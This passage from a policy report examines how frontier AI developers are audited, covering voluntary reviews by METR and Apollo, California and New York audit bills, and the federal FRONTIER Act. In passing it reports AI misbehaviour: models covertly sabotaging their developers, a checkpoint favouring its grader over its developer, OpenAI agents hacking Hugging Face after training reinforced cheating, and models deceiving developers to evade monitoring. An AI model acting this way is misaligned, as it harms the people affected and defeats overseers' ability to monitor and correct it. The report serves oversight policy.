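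The protection was incomplete because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the enclave was secure. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google had released a year earlier. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. The pilot therefore tested a tool that auditors could use and did not examine Google's safety practices. The enclave added less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, and standard contracts could presumably reduce it.

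### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation firm METR has come closest to publishing audit reports. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it released three reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In each report, Anthropic argued that the risk was low, and METR judged the argument. This is narrower than an assessment in which outsiders choose which dangers to investigate.

METR (2025) examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model covertly works against the people using it. Anthropic shared both full and redacted drafts, and METR asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times as a result, and METR found the redactions justified. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

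METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that some parts needed more analysis.

The third review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to the wording of the survey's most important question. The lowest available answer was a less than 50 percent chance that the model could replace such a researcher within three months,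 so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, after contacting five employees who had initially given other answers. The reviewers learned from Anthropic's private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers of the public report could not have discovered. METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

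METR publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning and concluded that the company's evidence was inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in a dangerous field.

The agreement between Anthropic and METR gave Anthropic the right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

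The timing limited what the review could achieve. METR began on 6 March 2026 and sent its final versions to Anthropic on 27 April, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. Neither Anthropic's report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, the company's newer model. Outside review has also not become routine. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) states that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

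### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 for strategic deception and sabotage. But Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch, and that developers sometimes changed the model during the evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results.

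Apollo argues that testing the nearly finished model is not enough, because signs of scheming (a model's covert efforts to subvert its developer) may appear during training and then disappear from view. It wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training, the training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. In one study, Apollo compared saved versions from an experimental training run of OpenAI's o3 model and found a change that it could not have seen by testing only a late version. In one scenario, a late version followed its grader's preferences over its developer's 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version.

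The scope agreed with a developer can limit what outside investigators establish, as an incident in 2026 showed. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three investigators from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to MINT Research, they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, which let them establish much of what the agents did. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI examined that question itself, and its finding that a training run had reinforced complex cheating was the only explanation available to the public.

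In September 2026, several frontier developers promised outside evaluators employee-like access, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and would set its own priorities within that run.

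The terms for Apollo improve on those of METR's earlier review. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not assess.

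Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised in September. Goodfire's independence is also questionable, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

A dispute over access broke out within three weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whichever side is right, the evaluators' main remedy was to complain in public.

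### Compliance reviews and formal standards

Homewood and colleagues noted that by May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to hiring outsiders to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. These reviews would be the closest voluntary equivalent of the Illinois audit. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedents for outside assessments of a frontier developer's risk culture or internal processes. METR's reviews are not a substitute for these assessments, because a developer can make a sound argument that a model is safe and still break a promise about when to test it.

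Formal standards deal more directly with a company's processes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including competence and impartiality. NetChoice's complaint that there are no certified auditors or established methods is therefore too broad if it covers AI governance in general.

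The claim that audit standards are immature is much closer to the truth for frontier risk. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a bank that screens loan applications as well as to a company that trains frontier models. A certifier could check that a developer had assessed the risk of bioweapon misuse and put someone in charge of managing it. The standard does not specify a bioweapon test, a result that should stop a release, or how to tell whether a model behaves differently when tested. An Illinois auditor could use the standard's methods for examining internal controls but would have to look elsewhere for technical criteria.

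NIST, the US standards agency, has also piloted ways to evaluate AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with seven applications from five organisations. Evaluators tested the models directly, tried to provoke failures and had people use the applications in the field. This three-part design could be useful for frontier audits, but the trial covered only television spoilers, meal planning and finding routes. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, and its work with the UK's AI Security Institute uncovered problems that developers fixed before release. However, these tests don't check whether a company kept its promises.

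### The precedent of SOC 2

SOC 2, which is used in cloud computing, is the best example of an assurance standard that spread without a general legal mandate. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant uses criteria from the AICPA to examine how well a service company's controls protect its customers' data. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

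Business customers made SOC 2 common by refusing to buy cloud software from companies that could not produce a report. This supports the critics' view that standards can mature through market demand. But when the AICPA created SOC 2, it already had attestation standards, licensed accountants and a system for disciplining them.

Security specialists often complain that SOC 2 has become a formality. The audited company designs its own controls and decides which systems the report covers. It can buy software that supplies ready-made policies and collects the evidence, and it can shop for a cheap auditor. Many customers check only that a report exists, not which systems it leaves out or which controls failed. Checkbox compliance can therefore develop without a legal mandate, because customers' purchasing requirements can encourage it as readily as a law can.

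Market demand may also be weaker for frontier safety than for cloud security, because a cloud customer suffers if its provider leaks its records, while much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people who never bought it. The Decoder suggests that insurers as well as business customers could push developers towards audits. Insurers have a stronger motive than customers because they would have to pay claims, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harms from AI.

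### How far voluntary work has come

Voluntary audits have produced methods that mandatory auditors could use, including secure enclaves, reviews of unredacted documents and rules for reporting gaps in the evidence. They have produced fewer results that readers can compare. Model test results come closest to being comparable, because an evaluator can run the same test on models from several companies. METR also used the same broad headings in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, such as the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis. But METR's reviews, its investigation at OpenAI and Apollo's assessment answered different questions under separately negotiated agreements, so readers cannot use them to judge which company manages risk better.

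Under all of these agreements, the developer could limit outsiders' access. The Illinois Act gives auditors a right of access that the developer cannot limit, but it does not say who decides which materials they need. The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI suggests that this omission will matter, because even a willing developer and an experienced evaluator disagreed about scope almost immediately.

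Unfavourable findings have been made public, most clearly METR's criticism of the employee survey. This case is encouraging because Anthropic allowed publication and METR expected the company to correct its report. It is weaker evidence about developers in general, since a company that volunteers for review is probably more willing to accept criticism than one that refuses.

The expectation of new laws probably drove some of this work. AVERI supported the bill that became the Illinois law and presented its pilot as a way to provide the secure access that audit laws will require. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access and time. OpenAI described its November agreements as meeting commitments under the White House Accord, so political pressure played a part even without a statute.

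But outside testing began before these pressures. OpenAI's arrangements for GPT-4 date from 2023, when no US state had a frontier AI law. Developers can benefit from finding faults before their customers do, and model testing, which serves this interest, has grown the most without a mandate. The Illinois law will require checks on whether a company kept its promises, the kind of audit that has grown the least. If developers commission such checks mainly because they expect a mandate, postponing it could delay the practice that auditors need to develop their standards.

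## Audit clauses in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York have several times proposed mandatory audits of frontier developers, then removed the requirement before the bill became law. Both states now have transparency laws that require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but neither state requires them to hire an auditor to check compliance. The trade groups wanted something close to this in Illinois, so the two states offer a test of whether audit standards mature while lawmakers wait.

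### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

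The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to establish auditing standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that followed. The board, which the Illinois Act lacks, would have done some of the work that Manheim and colleagues want from a permanent standards board.

The audit under SB 1047 would have been harder than the one in Illinois. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, so an auditor checking compliance could hardly have avoided judging how much risk was reasonable. Amy Bos of NetChoice told Illinois legislators that no auditor could make that judgment. Her objection would have been a fair criticism of SB 1047, but it did not fit the Illinois bill.

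Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in high-risk settings, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and could not wait for a catastrophe. The veto is therefore not evidence that he thought audits were premature.

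Audits were also a minor theme in the public argument over the bill. In March 2024, while the legislature was considering SB 1047, Anthropic said it expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing. It thought it was not obvious which standards would work, and proposed building a prototype and studying the results to find out. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

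### An audit due in 2030

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. The report recommended third-party assessments and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, traces California's current approach to this report. Under this approach, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

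Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added annual audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee explained in its July analysis that the audits would start in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. It presented the audits as carrying out the experts' recommendation for third-party assessment, although such assessment can take many other forms.

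The clause lasted less than two months. By 11 September, legislators had removed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis. In the same period they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took whistleblower protection away from contractors. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. The analysis does not link the removal of the audits to any particular objection. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

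A start date more than four years away evidently did not save the clause. Either its opponents were mainly concerned about something other than time, or they expected to have to comply by then even if auditors were not ready.

Other California bills lost audit clauses too. The table draws on the committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July 2026.

| Bill | Audit clause in an earlier version | What happened |
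|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier models) | Annual audits of compliance with the developer's own protocol, from 2030 | Became law without the clause |
| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Regular audits, with a public summary | Became law without the clause |
| AB 1064 (chatbots and children) | Regular audits, with full access to documents | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 503 (AI in health care) | Audits for biased effects, with a public summary | Still before the Assembly in July 2026, without the clause |

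The committee explained the pattern using a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to be certified professionals, bound by clear standards and answerable for misconduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how, not a lack of interest in audits. This is plausible but probably incomplete. SB 53 lost its audit clause alongside concessions unrelated to auditors, such as the lower penalty, and companies may have wanted less scrutiny.

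Similarly, an early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required annual independent audits, but the enacted law does not. It is unclear why legislators dropped the clause.

### Preparing auditors before requiring audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

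SB 813 began as a very different bill. In April 2025 it would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill, and it stalled that May.

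The version before the Assembly in July 2026 addressed the lack of standards much more directly. A commission of experts and officials would have written two sets of audit standards, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about fields as different as health care, finance and transportation. The committee suggested giving the commission more staff or relying on working groups.

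On 24 August, less than a week before the final votes, legislators removed the commission and its duty to write standards. The bill then passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will recognise independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must publish criteria for expertise and independence, design an application process, and set procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its work or fails to keep proper records. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

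Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. It must report the groups' findings to the legislature, but the law sets no deadline. Under the final law, the agency only identifies standards that others have written. Transparency Coalition describes the two laws as working together to create industry standards, which was a fair account of the July version.

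AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a Senate fiscal analysis from August 2025.

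Legislators also softened the bill. The registry was originally due in 2027. According to CalMatters, an earlier text barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, and it also bans conflicting interests more broadly. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer could therefore apply within days of finishing the audit.

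The two laws mainly address one of the three gaps that critics identify, the supply of trustworthy auditors. They do less about the lack of an audit standard and almost nothing about the lack of criteria, since developers will go on writing their own frameworks. They also come late for Illinois, where the audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before the registry is due.

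### Objections to the voluntary system

Industry groups called even these measures premature. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce warned at a hearing on AB 1405 that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Her warning is somewhat persuasive, because a client may treat a registration number as proof of competence. The law's official summary describes fees, disclosures and rules on independence, but no test of an auditor's skill.

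In a letter about SB 813 dated 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued instead that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before it builds a system for approving the organisations that would do the checking. It noted that the state had not yet made that decision and had no general audit requirement. It also warned that official approval could favour particular methods before the field had matured, which is a version of the lock-in argument.

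A legislature that accepted the objections raised in both Illinois and California could introduce neither an audit duty nor a system for approving auditors. NetChoice opposed an audit duty because there were no standards or certified auditors, and the Business Software Alliance opposed a system for approving auditors because there was no audit duty. The two groups are separate, and neither contradicted itself. CCIA comes closer to inconsistency. It asked Illinois to consider, before requiring audits, whether auditors needed a licence or certification, and it had already joined the letter against California's registry. But the letter concerned an earlier version of AB 1405, and the groups had asked for a more complete system than the bill offered.

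The lock-in argument is weaker against SB 813 than against a law that requires a specific audit method. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the goal as an independent way to evaluate whether safeguards perform as intended, and the law does not prescribe a test for this. IVOs may choose different methods and must report a summary of them every year. As a result, two state-approved IVOs could examine the same model and produce results that can't be compared.

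The Business Software Alliance also doubted that audits would stay voluntary. Under SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Companies might therefore buy audits to protect themselves, which would give auditors some paid work without a mandate.

The industry was divided. OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance but supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The accounting firm EY is also a member, and supporters of the Illinois law expect it to be one of the firms doing the audits.

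### New York's second attempt

In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add outside verification to the RAISE Act, which he had sponsored in the Senate. The bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would require each large developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year. It would take effect about a month after becoming law, long before the state had decided who was qualified to do the work.

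The state office that administers the RAISE Act would have until 1 July 2028 to write the detailed rules on how verifiers earn and lose accreditation, how much access developers must give them, and what a report must contain. From 1 January 2029, developers could hire only accredited verifiers. The office would then review its rules every year and update them to account for changes in the market, gaps found in practice, and new scientific knowledge about catastrophic risk.

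The bill deals with several weaknesses of the Illinois Act. Illinois does not specify who decides which materials an auditor needs, a question that New York's office would answer at least in part by regulation. The New York verifier would also have to report:

- where the developer's framework is too unclear to audit properly
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful
- whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings.

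The first of these is the most useful answer to the complaint that frameworks are vague. An Illinois auditor may find no deviation from a promise to test "as appropriate", but a New York verifier would have to identify the wording as a problem, and could do so without an agreed measure of acceptable risk. The developer would not have to change the wording, but the state could read the criticism, and the public might see it in the verifier's published summary.

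The bill is weakest in its early years. Until 2029 it would bar financial ties between developer and verifier, and fees that depend on the result, but it has no competence test, so the neighbour Senator Curran worried about in Illinois could do the work. A short competence clause like the Illinois one would fix this without delaying the first reports. The bill also leaves open how a verifier should gather evidence. The office would not have to write an audit standard, though it could set requirements for accredited verifiers to protect the quality of their work.

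### The Assure Act

On 7 December 2026, less than three months after Newsom signed the two laws on auditors, news outlets reported that California legislators had introduced a much stronger bill, the Assure Act. It would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the development process.

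Auditors working inside a company could notice problems that an annual visit would miss, such as a change to a model between its last test and its release. The closest precedent, the placement of outside evaluators at OpenAI, quickly led to a dispute over scope. A law could settle such disputes by giving auditors a right of access.

The power to halt training raises a harder problem, because an official who stops a training run has to judge that the model is dangerous, not just that the company has broken a promise. If officials relied on auditors for that judgement, the auditors would be assessing adequacy, the kind of work with the least mature methods, and their assessment would have immediate consequences. Officials would depend much less on agreed standards if they used the power only in a clear emergency, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

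### What the transparency laws can verify

Illinois largely copied its transparency duties from California's SB 53 and then added an audit, so comparing the two laws shows what California gave up. One example is the developer that promised to run a bioweapon test on the final version of each model but changed its second model after the test.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. Anyone can check that the report appeared on time and that it mentions a given test. But if the developer tested a different version from the one it released, the mismatch would probably stay hidden, because no outsider can routinely see the test logs. An Illinois auditor could find it by comparing the two version numbers.

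California has other ways of learning about such a breach, but each depends on someone coming forward or something going wrong. The law protects an employee who manages safety risks and reports the breach, but not a contractor who ran the test. It prohibits developers from making materially false statements but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, which could excuse a manager who did not know about the late change. Developers must also keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, so an investigator with a reason to look could read it later.

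Incident reporting also has gaps. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. An event like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not meet either test.

The basic argument for audits is that a law "has no bite" if nobody can test compliance, as Carnegie Mellon University researcher Sarah Cen put it in a presentation, *CA bills on AI auditing* (Cen, 2026). This is somewhat too strong for SB 53, since the threat of a whistleblower or a lawsuit probably deters some false claims. It fits the duty to follow a framework better, because a company can break that duty without leaving a public trace. Cen also listed questions that supporters had yet to settle, including who should pay for audits and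 how to keep them from becoming a box-checking exercise.

### What the states gained and lost by waiting

The strongest argument for California's approach is that transparency had to come first. Auditors can't check whether developers keep their promises until those promises are in writing, and SB 53 has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026. The law also gave Illinois and New York a tested text to borrow. Ziosi and colleagues defend it as a way to produce evidence when acting too early could entrench bad policy and acting too late could expose people to serious harm. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

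Much of the official evidence has not been published yet. The first public summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due in January 2027, so the legislators who drafted S10373 and the Assure Act could not have used them. SB 53 also set no particular standard for what developers disclose, which limits comparisons between companies.

Waiting for audit standards to mature helps only if someone develops them in the meantime, and California's government did little to develop them. For two years after the veto of SB 1047, no state body was assigned to write or collect standards. Progress came instead from voluntary work by groups such as METR and AVERI, and from audit firms and researchers in other fields. When the legislature did consider creating a body to write standards, it dropped the proposal within weeks.

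Abandoning the two clauses had different consequences. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, auditors would have begun work in 2026, two years before those in Illinois. Their first reports would probably have been poor, like the first Sarbanes-Oxley control audits, and the bill's ban on unreasonable risk would have forced auditors to make judgements they could not support. But a public board could have corrected the methods, and Illinois could have learned from the mistakes.

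Dropping the audit clause from SB 53 has not yet reduced the number of audits in California, because none was due before 2030. But it removed a fixed date from which accounting firms and evaluation labs could have expected paying clients in the state where several of the largest developers are based. The Illinois law has since given them an earlier date, and California's registry gives them rules to prepare for, but California still does not require frontier developers to hire them.

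## The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals of 2026

A federal law could displace the Illinois audit requirement before it takes effect. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require an annual compliance audit of each large frontier developer. The very largest would also need a continuing assessment of whether their precautions are adequate. The compliance audit has a fixed start date, but the assessment would begin only after the government had licensed someone to do it, and the bill sets no deadline for licensing.

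### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, eight days after the Illinois House passed its audit bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

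Under the draft, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the IVO would have checked whether the developer followed its framework and judged whether the framework was good enough. Because both tasks required a licensed IVO, even a simple check of test dates would have had to wait until the licensing system was in place.

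Much of the opposition concerned the draft's proposed three-year override of state and local laws aimed at AI model development. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to it. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a much-revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. The new bill separated the two jobs, so a developer could hire a compliance auditor who had no licence. It also limited the override of state laws to a few subjects but removed its three-year expiry date.

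### Two sizes of developer

Both duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The U.S. House text sorts these companies by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates' figures.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
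| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Annual compliance audit | Yes, by a competent third party | Yes, on the same terms |
| Ongoing assessment of adequacy | No | Yes, by a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months |

The spending test would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would fall below the Illinois revenue threshold but would need a federal audit. One that had earned almost nothing would not need an audit under either law, however capable its models were.

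The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, that company could stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

The bill's compliance audit is narrower than the one in Illinois. Both audits cover the developer's internal controls, but the federal auditor would check compliance only with the developer's own framework. The Illinois auditor must also consider duties such as the ban on misleading statements. However, the federal auditor would have a clearer right of access, covering staff and computer systems as well as documents. As in Illinois, the bill does not specify who decides what access is "reasonably necessary".

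The bill also addresses vague frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days of enactment and review those requirements every year. The office could, for example, require each framework to name its bioweapon test, the model version to be tested and the result that would stop a release. That would give auditors firmer criteria than Illinois does, but the bill does not require the office to be so specific.

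### How much risk is acceptable

The IVO would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose two assessors agree that a model will bring $1 billion in benefits and that a disaster involving it would cause $100 billion in damage. One estimates the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of $100 million, and finds the safeguards acceptable. The other estimates it at 1 in 50, which gives an expected loss of $2 billion, and finds them unacceptable. These figures are invented, but real assessors would have little evidence for choosing between such estimates.

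The definition also sets no upper limit on risk. A developer could justify weaker safeguards by showing that its model was more useful, even if the people at risk gained little from it. The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could narrow the range of possible verdicts by prescribing how assessors estimate risks and benefits.

An unfavourable assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it had responded or planned to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would have to report the opinion to the Under Secretary, but the bill itself does not require the developer to make the recommended changes. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who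 could suspend work on the model or its use.

A mistaken verdict would usually cost the developer money and embarrass it without keeping its model off the market, which partly answers the objection that assessment methods are too immature for a mandate. For the same reason, however, a developer could receive a correct warning and release the model anyway.

### Licensing as a guard against lock-in

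The bill does not prescribe a method for assessing adequacy. Each organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, measurements and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date as AI changes. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels, and could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable mitigation. No honest applicant could pass that test if it were read literally, so the office would probably have to read it more loosely.

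The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that changes in technology had made its methods obsolete. A federal IVO could therefore lose its licence if it kept using single-question bioweapon tests after researchers had shown that long conversations drew out more dangerous help. In Illinois, an auditor could keep using those tests as long as its clients and the Attorney General accepted them.

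An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would have a defence if it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to improve its methods before anyone forces it to. It also gives the IVO a reason to protect its licence by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

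Revocation works only if someone notices that a method is out of date. The bill requires reviews of the framework rules every year and of the size thresholds every two years, but it sets no schedule for reviewing licences and no expiry date for them. The office may also hesitate to revoke a licence when only two or three IVOs exist. Clients of the IVO that lost its licence would need another licensed IVO or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the bill contains no waiver for a shortage. The rules on corrective action that the bill requires could give the office a milder option.

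The Under Secretary would have some of the powers that let the PCAOB improve audits of internal controls. The office could read an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials, change the minimum requirements for assessments, and order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If the office asked a second IVO to repeat the first one's work, it would learn how much competent assessors disagree. But the Under Secretary would oversee assessments of only a few companies and would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, while the PCAOB had hundreds of audits to compare and some independence from politicians.

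The bill would control compliance auditors much less tightly. It refers to "generally accepted auditing approaches" where Illinois uses "standards". Auditors could adopt better methods without a change in the law, but nobody would approve their first methods or make them replace old ones. The Under Secretary would receive their reports but would have no stated right to see the supporting records. The bill's main safeguard against lock-in therefore applies to the adequacy assessment, where the methods are weakest, and not to the compliance audit.

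IVOs would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. An injured person, or someone acting for them, could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be found to have committed such misconduct. Congress took the opposite approach in 1933, when it made accountants liable for ordinary negligence. Immunity may be necessary to attract assessors, since lawsuits over one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

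The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market and how independent they are. The reports would give early warning of a shortage of IVOs. They would not have to cover the quality of IVOs' methods or the market for compliance auditors.

### When the duties would begin

The bill's deadlines run from the day it becomes law. The last column of the table uses hypothetical dates of 1 July 2027 for enactment and a year later for the first licence.

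| Step | Deadline in the bill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on frameworks and IVO licences | 180 days after enactment | 28 December 2027 |
| Large developers publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors | One year after enactment | 1 July 2028 |
| First report on the IVO market | One year after enactment | 1 July 2028 |
| First IVO licence | None | 1 July 2028 |
| Very large developers hire an IVO | One year after the first licence for an IVO with room for a client | 1 July 2029 |
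| First assessment report | Within about six months, since IVOs must report at least that often | About 1 January 2030 |

Developers that reach either size after the general deadline would have 90 days to hire an auditor. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the first compliance audit. As in Illinois, the framework and the auditor are due on the same day, so there may be little conduct to audit at first.

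Developers would have to hire compliance auditors a year after enactment even if the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline for the government's rules. In that case, they might have to write their frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements.

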